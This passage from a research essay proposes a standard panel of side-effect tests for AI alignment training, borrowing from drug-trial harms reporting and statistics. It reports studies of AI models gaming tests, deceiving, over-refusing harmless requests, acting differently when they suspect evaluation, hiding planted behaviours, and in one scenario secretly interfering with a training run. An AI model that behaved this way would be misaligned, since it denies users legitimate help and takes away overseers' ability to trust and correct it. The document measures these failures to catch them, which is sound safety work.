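The CONSORT Harms 2022 update built the items on harms into the main checklist. Colcott and colleagues scored the randomised MDMA trials against it. *Assessment of Harms Reporting Quality in Randomized Controlled Trials of Aesthetic Rhinoplasty* (Behroozian, Ripan and colleagues, 2024) did the same for trials of cosmetic nose surgery. *Adverse Events Reporting Quality of Randomized Controlled Trials of COVID-19 Vaccine* (Yuniar, Pratiwi and colleagues, 2022) used a version of the 2004 list.

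| Review | Trials | Median share of items met | Range | Trials rated adequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colcott and colleagues (MDMA therapy) | 8 | 50% | 21–64% | 0 |
| Behroozian and colleagues (nose surgery) | 58 | 33% | 16–83% | 2 |
| Yuniar and colleagues (COVID-19 vaccines) | 61 | 71% | 33–95% | 36 |

These scores are only roughly comparable. The list for nose surgery has 40 items, including general ones such as how the researchers randomised patients. Marking trials against a checklist that came out after most of them is also a little unfair, though the 2004 version already covered much of the same information.

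The vaccine trials show that good reporting is possible. About 85% actively looked for adverse events, and all reported the number of deaths and serious events, even when it was zero. Many were early trials in which safety was a main question, and regulators and the public were watching closely. Even so, only 31% described their plans for monitoring harms and their rules for stopping if the vaccine proved harmful.

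A reporting checklist seems to achieve little if nobody enforces it. Reports of nose surgery trials met an average of 38% of the CONSORT checklist's items in journals that endorsed it and 34% in other journals, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only 58 trials, the comparison could have missed a modest benefit, but endorsement clearly did not bring most reports up to standard.

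A legal duty appears to work better. US law requires many trials to post their adverse events in a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. Colcott and colleagues were able to compare the registry with published articles for five MDMA trials. The registry listed 1,487 non-serious events, while the articles listed 661. The articles also left out four of 13 serious events across eight trials. All four were in people assigned to MDMA, and one was a case of suicidal behaviour. Some of the others, such as a broken collarbone, may have had nothing to do with the drug, but readers of the articles could not judge that for themselves. The law doesn't guarantee complete records, since two of the MDMA trials had no registry entry. This suggests that if AI developers were given a list of recommended side-effect tests, somebody would also have to check that they had reported all the results and be able to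 delay a publication or release if they had not.

### Harms that get through

About three quarters of adverse drug reactions depend on the dose and follow from the drug's known effects in the body, according to *Phenotypic similarity of adverse drug reactions and disease phenotypes is a bridge*. The rest can't be predicted from the drug's known pharmacology, so panels and animal studies are unlikely to reveal them. Even a small trial can reveal such a harm if it is common enough, but only after participants have suffered it. In a trial of fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug, five of 15 patients died of liver and kidney failure and two others needed emergency liver transplants.

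Researchers usually choose a trial's size to detect the benefit, which often leaves too few patients to detect an uncommon harm. The 61 vaccine trials had about 402,000 participants in total, spread over many different vaccines. Yet European regulators confirmed unusual blood clots as a very rare side effect of the AstraZeneca vaccine only in April 2021, when it was already in public use. For harms that rare, regulators depend on reports collected after approval.

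## A standard panel of side-effect tests for alignment methods

Drug companies can start from a recommended list of 44 proteins when they test a new compound, but AI developers have no such list. Ulurmak and Kurban looked for a single broad set of safety tests that companies apply consistently to leading models but found none.

A panel of side-effect tests for alignment methods could have three parts: a fixed core of tests for every method, extra tests chosen for the particular method, and an open search for faults that nobody thought to list. Nobody has tried this whole proposal, but researchers have tried much of it separately, and their results show which parts matter most.

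### The closest existing practice

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and reward hacking. Each agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, wrote a training program, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and sent the model to a separate evaluator. The agent kept trying for up to 48 hours. In total, the agents proposed 1,601 methods.

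The evaluator scored each method on three to five tests of the failure it targeted. It also ran MMLU, GSM8K (a mathematics benchmark), and IFEval (which checks whether a model follows precise instructions). It disqualified a method if its 95% confidence interval on any of these three benchmarks lay entirely below the original model's. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the original model on another test that the agents had never seen.

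These runs measured one failure at a time, so they could not have caught a method that reduced deception by making the model more sycophantic. Chen and colleagues therefore ran twelve agents for a week on each of two larger open models, scoring ten kinds of harm together. An AI auditor held 548 conversations with each trained model, and the methods had to pass four more checks:

- **Coherence.** A model that babbles gives a judge nothing to object to, so it looks harmless.
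- **Evaluation awareness.** The model must not show more signs of recognising the test than the untrained model did.
- **No regression.** None of the ten harms may get significantly worse.
- **Over-refusal.** The model must not refuse harmless requests measurably more often.

Each score in the table combines how many of the ten harms a method reduced and by how much, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

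| | GLM-4-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models scored | 340 | 227 |
| Passed every check | 267 | 137 |
| Rejected | 73 | 90 |
| Rejections that involved over-refusal | 69 | 84 |
| Best score among models that passed | 21.6 | 38.7 |
| Best score among all models | 48.0 | 54.4 |

Nearly all the rejected models failed the over-refusal check. Without that check, the winner of the 32B run would have scored more than twice as high but habitually refused harmless requests. The no-regression check rejected only two models across both runs, although small losses were common. Help with harmful tasks got worse in 135 of the 340 GLM models, but rarely by a statistically significant amount.

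One weakness of these checks is that a model passes unless a test shows a significant worsening, which small or noisy tests seldom do. The winning GLM model's interval for over-refusal began at the limit. The checks also compare each model with the untrained one rather than a control arm, so they can't separate the method's effects from general drift.

The most realistic experiment used an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, wrote training data for it and tried more than 50 versions in about 60 hours. Chen and colleagues rejected any version that significantly worsened over-refusal, evaluation awareness or any of the ten failures. The best version used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% in the alignment audit. The released Opus 4.8, after the company's full alignment training, scored 72%.

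The result is impressive for so little data, but the audit covered only the ten failures. Chen and colleagues say their methods may harm capabilities they did not measure, and that they did not test whether the gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### What system cards report

Companies publish broader results in system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a model before release. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than its predecessor and hallucinated less. But it was slightly more likely to give "wet blanket" replies, which discourage or moralise, and much more likely to mention that it was being tested. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports little over-refusal. In long conversations, the model handled the topic of biological weapons better than its predecessor, but handled surveillance and influence operations worse.

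OpenAI and Google report on some of the same topics. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on cheating and on whether the model recognised tests and deliberately underperformed.

So the companies already measure much of what a panel would contain, but for released models rather than individual methods. For example, the Sonnet 5 card can't show whether the training that reduced sycophancy also caused the wet-blanket replies.

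Evaluation awareness scores are of little use without a measure of how that awareness affects behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, but that the system card gives little detail on how the choices changed. Outsiders also can't always repeat the tests. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports this for several of the strongest benchmark results. A standard panel should therefore use at least one public test for each item.

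### A fixed core for every method

The core of the panel would test seven properties. Five are included because researchers have seen alignment methods or similar training disturb them: broad misalignment, calibration and abstention, sycophancy, over-refusal and capability. The other two, evaluation awareness and the candour of written reasoning, are included because a change in either can make the other results misleading.

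Some evidence suggests that a short list of tests can catch many side effects. In the steering experiments by Ong and colleagues, the size of a side effect depended mainly on which behaviour they measured, so some behaviours change easily whatever the intervention. The side effects on 67 behaviours also followed only about five independent patterns. But how safety-related behaviours fitted these patterns varied between model families, so the core list can't be much shorter than this.

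Every test would compare the trained model with both the original model and a control arm, using several seeds. For each item, the table lists an additional comparison and when to test besides at the end of training.

| Core item | Instrument | Specific comparison | Extra times to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad misalignment | Schreiber and Goldstein's 240 unfinished sentences, and open questions fixed in advance | Same questions in an unusual format, such as code | Several checkpoints |
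| Calibration and abstention | Factual questions, and a sample of unanswerable ones from AbstentionBench | Same prompt format for every model | After each pass over the data |
| Sycophancy | False claims, correct claims, opinions and requests for personal advice | Same question with no view from the user | Turns 1, 5 and 20 of a conversation |
| Over-refusal | Harmless requests, each matched with a risky one | Refusal of the risky request | Turns 1, 5 and 20, and after adding any filter |
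| Capability | MMLU, GSM8K, IFEval and a task from the intended use | With and without worked examples | After compressing the model |
| Evaluation awareness | Mentions of being tested in all the other tests | Similar tasks from real use | Whenever another item is tested |
| Candour of written reasoning | Questions with a planted hint, and coding tasks with a loophole | Records of what the model did | After any stage that could score the reasoning |

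All the core tests should be rerun after updates and after a few kinds of fine-tuning that customers commonly do, since some faults appear only after fine-tuning. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

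#### Checking the instruments

Kaplan's experiments show how to check such tests before relying on them. He wrote 30 questions for each of two behaviours, self-interest and acceptance of human oversight, and worded each question six ways. He first compared two sets of answers from the same model, where the difference should be zero. He then fine-tuned copies of the model on medical advice, raising the share of subtly harmful answers in steps, to see how small a change the questions could detect. They reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points.

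Two of his findings affect how developers should run the core. In a preliminary run across seven behaviours, individual behaviours changed but the overall score did not, so the panel should report each item separately. More surprisingly, a Qwen model that reasoned before answering behaved normally even when three quarters of its training advice was harmful, but with reasoning switched off it got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Developers should test both settings, because customers often turn reasoning down to save money.

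Results from one model may not carry over to another. Yoshida and colleagues found that, for many categories of harmful request, the variation between fine-tuned models was larger than the average change. A method meant for general use therefore needs testing on at least two model families.

#### Grading severity

Cancer trials grade each adverse event by severity, and a panel could grade individual answers the same way. Three grades seem enough to start.

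| Core item | Grade 1, mild | Grade 2, moderate | Grade 3, severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad misalignment | Makes a callous remark | Gives advice likely to cost the user money | Encourages violence, or hides its actions from its operator |
| Calibration and abstention | Confident error about trivia | Confident error that wastes a day's work | Confident error about a drug dose |
| Sycophancy | Empty praise | Endorses a false belief or poor plan | Endorses a delusion or dangerous plan |
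| Over-refusal | Lectures the user, then helps | Refuses a harmless request | Refuses urgent help, such as first aid |
| Capability | Writes more clumsily | Fails a routine task it used to manage | Makes hidden mistakes in work where errors can injure people |
| Evaluation awareness | Mentions a test but behaves the same | Takes more care when it suspects a test | Behaves safely only when it suspects a test |
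| Candour of written reasoning | Leaves out a hint it used | Leaves out a shortcut it took | Gives a false account of a harmful action |

Developers should report the rate of each grade rather than an average. If a method removes a hundred cases of empty praise and adds one endorsed delusion, the average still improves. People should also grade a sample of answers from every arm to check that the AI judge's errors are similar before and after training.

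### Tests chosen for the method

To choose the extra tests, a developer can ask what else a model could learn that would earn the same reward. One of the agents in Chen and colleagues' study did this for deception. Its target model could answer a question correctly but gave a wrong answer when the user added pressure, such as the offer of a tip. Training the model to ignore the added text could also teach it to ignore harmless instructions, such as "answer in one sentence", so the agent included training examples where the model should obey them. A developer using this fix should test whether the model still follows formatting instructions, which a general deception test would not cover.

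Earlier experiments suggest extra tests for several other kinds of method:

- For training that removes refusals in one field, test refusals in neighbouring fields.
- For consistency training, test compliance with harmful requests, which rose in almost every run.
- For any penalty that could reach the written reasoning, count cheating in the finished work.
- For training towards a warmer or more supportive manner, test agreement with users who sound sad.

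Developers already have a more detailed panel for activation steering. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built SteerScope, a suite of 15 measures including fluency, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks, and used it on 23 methods. Stronger steering generally increased both the intended behaviour and the side effects. A weak method can therefore look safe just because it does little, so a fair comparison needs methods that produce the intended behaviour equally well. On prompts in other languages, the intended effect often persisted while the side effects got worse. Adding tests in a second language would be sensible for any method whose training data are all in one language.

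Developers should run a refusal test even when a steering direction looks unlike the model's refusal direction. Ong and colleagues found that the similarity between the two directions, a common shortcut for judging safety, did not correlate positively with the measured effect on refusal.

### Searching for unlisted harms

#### Auditing agents

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool for exploring a model's behaviour. A person describes a scenario in a few sentences. An auditor model plays the user and simulates any tools, and it can go back and try a different approach if the conversation is unproductive. A judge model scores the transcript on 36 qualities, such as whether the model deceived the user. The first release came with 111 scenarios, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more. Anthropic has since handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. An add-on can now run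 tests with a model's real system prompt and software, which makes it harder for the model to recognise them as tests.

Petri is well suited to comparing a model before and after training because its scores are more meaningful as relative measures than as absolute ones. Its scores are fairly noisy, though. When the judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Petri also depends on people to supply good scenarios, and the default scenarios cover only part of what might go wrong.

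Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, measured how often an auditing agent finds a deliberately planted fault. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users or opposing AI regulation, and not to admit it. An agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

| What the agent could use | Hidden behaviour found |
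|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and Petri transcripts from default scenarios | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that starts many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Even the best tool missed about four in ten. These figures may be too pessimistic for side effects, because ordinary training doesn't usually teach a model to deny its faults, and a developer can compare the trained model with the original. They may also be too optimistic, because ten guesses is generous, and a real search has no list of correct answers to check guesses against.

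The Petri transcripts still helped the agent identify deference to users, which it did in 41 of 64 attempts with them and 17 with chat alone, probably because deference shows best over several turns. For a behaviour concerning animal welfare, the transcripts reduced successful identifications from 60 to 37. These mixed results are a good reason to combine approaches.

Searching for harmful behaviour can also create a false difference between two models. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri to search AI agents for such behaviour. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with a training run in 11 of 20 attempts. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by such rates, because they had refined the scenario against a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Similarly, if auditors refined their scenarios only on the newly trained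 model, it would look worse than the original. Auditors should search both models equally, without knowing which is which, and rerun every promising scenario on both.

#### Comparing outputs

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues gave pairs of models 1,000 prompts from real users and had another AI model describe how the answers differed. They checked the descriptions on 500 new prompts. In a model trained to give risky financial advice, the method revealed harmful advice, invented facts and much shorter answers, which averaged 68 tokens instead of 496. A fixed test of misalignment would not have reported the change in length.

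The method missed the behaviour planted in another model, which was to assume that its users were women. Few of the prompts could reveal this behaviour, and the model seldom showed it even on those. Developers should add prompts from the model's intended use. They can also compare more than the text that models produce. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two models give to each next token, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares their internal features. Both methods identify possible differences that developers still need to check against the models' behaviour.

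#### Hands-on testers

A panel could make it easier to act on vague impressions, such as the testers' feeling that the GPT-4o update was slightly off. Testers would use the original and trained models side by side, without knowing which is which, and save any conversation that bothered them. The developer would then have to turn each repeated complaint into a small test and report the result. If testers repeatedly said a model seemed slightly off, for example, the developer might count how often each model praised a bad business plan.

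### A worked example

A company might want its assistant to stop giving in when users wrongly dispute an answer. It would train the assistant on pairs of responses in which the preferred one keeps the correct answer and the rejected one abandons it. It would train a control model on the same prompts and number of pairs, but choose the preferred responses without regard to whether they agree with the user.

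The obvious broader lesson for a model to learn is "never give way", so the company adds a test in which the user is right. Because of Sonnet 5, it also tests for replies that dampen the user's enthusiasm. It should pay particular attention to evaluation awareness. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that training models to be sycophantic made three of four significantly more aware of being tested, with little rise in misalignment. In Sonnet 5, sycophancy fell and awareness rose, so the company can't assume which way awareness will move when sycophancy changes.

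**All the numbers in this panel are invented.** They are percentages, averaged over four seeds per arm. Each limit is the largest acceptable change from the control arm, which the company set before training.

| Test | Original | Control | Method | Method minus control | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target:** accepts a false correction | 38 | 37 | 14 | −23 | −10 or lower |
| The same, at turn 20 | 52 | 51 | 41 | −10 | no rise |
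| The same, after later fine-tuning | 40 | 39 | 29 | −10 | no rise |
| Harmful answers to neutral questions | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Calibration error (ECE) | 12 | 15 | 16 | +1 | +3 |
| Answers unanswerable questions | 30 | 31 | 28 | −3 | +3 |
| Refuses harmless requests | 3 | 3 | 4 | +1 | +2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 71 | 70 | 70 | 0 | −2 |
| Mentions being tested | 6 | 7 | 15 | **+8** | +5 |
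| Uses a hint without saying so | 40 | 41 | 42 | +1 | +5 |
| **Extra:** rejects a correct correction | 8 | 9 | 21 | **+12** | +3 |
| **Extra:** wet-blanket replies | 4 | 4 | 6 | +2 | +3 |

The method is a clear success if judged only by the target measure. Its benefit shrinks in long conversations and after later training but doesn't disappear.

Evaluation awareness rose, so the model may be rejecting false corrections only when it suspects a test. The company looks at the answers that don't mention a test and finds that the model accepted false corrections in 16% of them, compared with 38% for the control arm. The improvement therefore seems real, although a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

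The rejected corrections are more serious. The model has partly learned to stand firm and not to judge who is right. Whether it now makes more mistakes depends on how often users are right. If $q$ is the share of disputes in which the user is right, the method avoids more mistakes than it causes when

$$23(1-q) > 12q, \quad\text{or}\quad q < \tfrac{23}{35} \approx 0.66$$

That might well hold for a quiz app, but probably not for a coding assistant, since a user who reports that a program crashes is usually right. The calculation also weights all mistakes equally, and the severity grades suggest they aren't equally serious. One in 20 wrongly rejected corrections was a grade 3 mistake, such as insisting on a wrong drug dose after a nurse had corrected it.

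Calibration stays within its limit because the method adds only one point to the control arm's result, but users would get the full rise from 12 to 16. The company should count all four points when it decides on a release, and look for the cause in its preference training generally.

The company decides to hold the release and change the training data. In the deception method described earlier, the agent used pairs of examples that differed only in whether the planted statement was true. The company could similarly add disputes in which the user is right and the model should give way. It should then run the whole panel again.

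### Objections to a standard panel

Developers may train their models to pass the panel, and Chen and colleagues show that this could make the scores worthless. When their agents optimised a single test of prompt injection, the best method achieved 71% of the possible improvement on that test, but −12% and 2% on two similar tests. Results for jailbreaks were much the same, and some methods scored well by refusing almost everything. When the agents optimised several tests for the same type of failure, the improvements carried over to an unseen test. A panel should therefore have several tests for each item, keep some hidden, and have an outside body replace them regularly. Developers should also log every attempt, because 26 of the 39 cases of cheating that Chen and colleagues caught were agents resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score.

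Training to reduce the listed harms is acceptable in itself. The panel serves its purpose if a developer adds harmless requests to the training data and the model really does refuse fewer of them.

No panel can test for harms that nobody has imagined, and the AuditBench results suggest that open-ended search will miss many of them too. A model that passes every test may therefore still have harmful side effects. Tests for sycophancy and over-refusal are worth running anyway, because these well-known problems still reach released models. When a search or a user finds a new side effect, developers can add a test for it to the next version of the panel.

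Small research groups may not be able to afford all this, but the core is cheaper than it looks, at least for small models. Seven items with 1,000 answers each, for the original model and four copies in each of the two arms, come to 63,000 answers. Assuming each answer costs a fifth of a cent to generate and judge, the total is $126. Training the eight copies would take four hours on one GPU, at the half hour per model that Chen and colleagues allowed. Long conversations, later fine-tuning and open search cost more. SteerScope handled a similar problem by running the cheap tests on all 500 of its steering targets and the expensive ones on 50. A small group could likewise run the core in full, sample the rest and state what it left out.

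The panel also doesn't set how many refused requests count as much as one endorsed delusion. Any single score would have to set this through its weights, where readers could easily miss it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that SteerScope's main finding, that no activation steering method beat simple prompting without more side effects, holds under their default way of combining side effects. Reporting the items separately leaves the weighing to whoever uses the method. The quiz company and the coding company could agree on every number in the invented panel and reasonably make different decisions.

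## Judging many outcomes and rare harms

Even if a panel reports each item separately, somebody has to decide which changes are real. With many tests, some will show a change by chance. A test with few questions can easily miss a real change, and it probably won't show a harm that affects one conversation in 50,000.

### False alarms

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when training has changed nothing. If a panel has 20 independent tests and the method affects none of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is

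$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

So nearly two thirds of harmless methods would seem to have a side effect. *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research* notes that even with ten tests, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%.

The best-known remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each must be significant at the 0.25% level, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across the panel below 5%. The correction also makes real harms easier to miss. A test with an 80% chance of detecting some effect at the 5% level has only a 41% chance at 0.25%. In a panel of 100 tests, the chance of detection falls to 25%, so a developer could hide a harm by adding tests of things that never change.

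The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the changes it flags. The developer first computes a p-value for each test, which is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if training had changed nothing. The developer then sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$-th with its limit, $qk/m$, where $q$ is the acceptable false discovery rate. The procedure flags the change with the largest p-value that is within its limit, and every change with a smaller p-value.

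Here is an invented panel of 20 tests with $q$ at 5%. The 14 tests not shown all have p-values above 0.2.

| Rank | Test | p-value | Limit | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agrees with false claims | 0.0004 | 0.0025 | yes |
| 2 | Refuses harmless requests | 0.0060 | 0.0050 | no |
| 3 | Mentions being tested | 0.0070 | 0.0075 | yes |
| 4 | Calibration error | 0.0090 | 0.0100 | yes |
| 5 | General knowledge | 0.0300 | 0.0125 | no |
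| 6 | Wet-blanket replies | 0.0450 | 0.0150 | no |

The procedure flags the first four, including the second, because the fourth is within its limit. Bonferroni would flag only the first, and an uncorrected panel would flag all six. A developer who would rather investigate some false positives than miss a harm can raise $q$; at 20%, the procedure flags all six.

The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positively related ones. *Comparative Reporting Patterns of Rabeprazole and Other Proton Pump Inhibitors in EudraVigilance* describes 108 tests on reports of drug reactions, where one report could count in several tests. The researchers used Benjamini–Hochberg, with Bonferroni as a stricter check, and also looked for effects in the same direction against all four comparison drugs. Panel tests are also related, since they all test the same model. A comparable check would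 be to see whether an effect has the same direction in two model families.

Strict correction for multiple comparisons makes sense for claims of benefit. If a developer tests a method on 20 alignment failures and advertises only the one that improved, other people may adopt a method that does nothing. Correction can be looser in a search for side effects, because a false alarm usually just means running a test again, while a missed harm reaches users.

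It is therefore reasonable to test at the ordinary 5% level and repeat only the flagged tests on new questions. A false alarm has a 5% chance of recurring in the repeat, so the chance of a false alarm across 20 tests is about 5%, as with Bonferroni. If each round has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, this procedure detects it 64% of the time, compared with 41% under Bonferroni.

#### Grouping related harms

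A single drug trial can record several hundred kinds of adverse event. *Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection* (de Abreu Nunes, Hooper and colleagues, 2024) reviews 18 methods that use the relationships between events, usually by grouping them by body system. Seven adjust p-values, typically counting an event as a signal only if both the event and its group pass a threshold. The other 11 are Bayesian and estimate all the effects together, so a moderate increase in one heart problem counts for more when other heart problems also increase than when it occurs alone.

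*The EUROmediCAT Network and Databases*, a paper on medicine safety in pregnancy, recommends a method of the first kind, the double false discovery rate. It is simple and performs better than the ordinary false discovery rate. Experts then review the signals, which the paper describes as the most important step.

Grouping a panel's results would help developers detect a small rise across several sycophancy tests. But it would make it harder to detect an isolated oddity, such as the science tutor that recommended whisky, so developers should also look at the ungrouped results. One of the Bayesian methods lets researchers give more weight to missing a severe harm than to a false alarm, which would fit the panel's severity grades.

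The results depend on how people form the groups, so developers should decide on the groups before testing. De Abreu Nunes and colleagues also found little sign that drug trials use these methods, and only the inventors have tested how well many of them work.

### False reassurance

A result that is not statistically significant doesn't show that nothing changed. Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly before training and 148 afterwards. Its score fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 2. The fall is not significant, but the model may well have lost substantial ability.

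Before the test, the developer chooses a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest worsening it will accept. The method passes only if the whole interval for the change stays within that margin. A method therefore fails if the test is small and noisy, whereas it would pass a test for a significant drop. The limits in the previous section's invented panel would work as margins if the developer compared them with the worse end of each interval instead of the average.

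#### How many questions it takes

Let $p$ be the accuracy of both models if the method is harmless, and $\delta$ the margin. With separate questions for each model, the number needed per model is

$$n = (1.96 + 1.28)^2 \times \frac{2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 allows at most a 2.5% chance of passing a method that is worse by the full margin. The 1.28 gives a harmless method a 90% chance of passing. To rule out a 2-point fall from 80%, $n$ is about $10.5 \times 0.32/0.0004$, or 8,400 questions per model. A 1-point margin needs four times as many questions, and a 5-point margin needs about 1,350.

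Asking both models the same questions can reduce this number, because only the questions that exactly one model gets right help to tell them apart. If $d$ is the share of such questions, $d$ replaces $2p(1-p)$ in the formula. When the two models' answers are unrelated, $d$ is 32% and the number stays the same. When $d$ is 16%, the test needs 4,200 questions, and at 10% it needs about 2,600. A fine-tuned model usually agrees with the original on most questions, so the reduction can be large.

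*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this kind of paired comparison whenever it is practical. In its example, the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and Miller reports that pairing reduces the variance by a third. The paper's own formula instead gives a reduction of a half, which matches the 16% case above.

#### A gate that lets large drops through

The capability gate that Chen and colleagues used reverses the burden of proof, rejecting a method only when its whole 95% interval lies below the original model's. The gate used 300 questions from MMLU and 200 each from GSM8K and IFEval.

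With 200 questions, a model that scores 80% has an interval from about 74.5% to 85.5%. The trained model fails only if its own interval ends below 74.5%, which means scoring about 68% or less. If the two models' answers are independent, a method that lowers the true score by 10 points would pass about two times in three, and one that lowers it by 2 points would pass 99% of the time.

Chen and colleagues estimate that the smallest drop the gate can catch is roughly 11 to 13 points, and they say that it rules out a collapse but not a smaller loss of capability. IFEval scores fell in all ten of their main runs, by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five of them, and all of these drops passed the gate.

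The ten falls together are stronger evidence than any one of them, but they are not independent. The ten runs started from only five different models, and one lucky baseline score would make every method trained from that model look worse. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, five independent comparisons would all show falls with a chance of 1 in 32. Treating all ten as independent would give 1 in 1,024, which overstates the evidence. The methods probably did make models somewhat worse at following precise instructions.

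Chen and colleagues could not have fixed the gate just by adding a 2-point margin, because with 200 separate questions per model, a harmless method would then have passed only about 7% of the time. They kept the tests small so that the gate could check each submitted method within minutes. That is sensible for screening, but the few winning methods should then be tested on more questions. The full MMLU test has 14,042 questions, enough for a 2-point margin if both models answer all of them.

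#### Saying how large a change could be hiding

When Kaplan found no significant change, he reported an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. For one model trained on mostly harmful medical advice, the bound on self-interested answers was 3 points either way. For several other comparisons, 30 questions were not enough to rule out a change of 5 points. Readers can compare the bound with the largest change they would consider negligible, which they couldn't do if he had reported only "no significant change".

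A bound applies only to the settings tested. Kaplan's 3-point bound on the gap held with reasoning switched on, but the gap was 30 points with reasoning switched off.

### Harms too rare to see

Suppose a developer runs $n$ independent trials and sees no case of some harm. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$, or roughly $e^{-np}$ when $p$ is small. Setting it equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

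$$e^{-np} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, a harm that never appears in 3,000 trials could still occur at a rate of up to 0.1%. If 500 million people each have one such conversation a week, that rate would mean up to 500,000 harmful conversations a week. Even three million trials with no cases would allow up to 500 a week.

The rule holds only if the judge catches every case. Kaplan's AI judge caught only 77% of medical answers known to be harmful. With that judge, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.13% after 3,000 trials with no detected harm.

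Real rates of harm are often too low for a panel to detect. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) found that in ordinary ChatGPT use, 63 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies contained disallowed harassment and about 5 contained disallowed extremist content. A random sample of 1,000 replies would have a 53% chance of containing no disallowed harassment.

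Comparing two low rates is even harder. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

#### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI estimate a new model's rates of unwanted behavior before release by replaying past conversations. They keep a real conversation up to a user's message, have the new model write the next reply, and grade it. Over several releases, their forecasts were mostly within a factor of five of the rates they later measured. In their largest error for GPT-5.4, the model used the browser as a calculator while pretending to search 21 times as often as predicted. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, but they were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least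 1.5.

They also calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour must be for their audit of real use to find it. They assumed that the audit, which covered about 700,000 conversations, would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times. For a 5% chance of missing any of up to ten new kinds, the threshold was 0.00286% of conversations, or about 1 in 35,000. This is nearly seven times the rule-of-three figure, because one appearance is not enough for an audit to detect a new pattern. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only a 10% chance of appearing at all in a sample of a million.

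#### Sampling from a worse model

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make rare answers common and then correct for having done so. They steer a copy of the model towards harmful behaviour, draw $k$ answers from it, and estimate the original model's rate as

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the original and the steered copy give to answer $x_i$, and $h$ is 1 if a judge finds the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original gives one harmful answer once in 10,000 times, and the steered copy gives the same answer one time in five. Among 500 answers from the copy, about 100 will be harmful. Each counts as $0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005$ of a case, so the estimate is $100 \times 0.0005/500$, which is the correct 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the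 original would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer.

Angell and colleagues tried this on 313 harmful requests with five open models. The estimates largely matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times as many answers. The researchers also tested sycophancy and hallucination, using 20 leading questions for each. The method was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was clearest for sycophancy, which was rarer. For the rarest answers, even the comparison based on 10,000 samples was unreliable, so the method's accuracy there is less certain.

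The method needs the model's weights and a reliable judge, and the tests covered only single replies from models that don't reason before answering. Each estimate also applies only to the exact wording of the prompt. The model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but the chance was 19% for the worst of 25 rewordings.

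#### Forecasting the worst prompt

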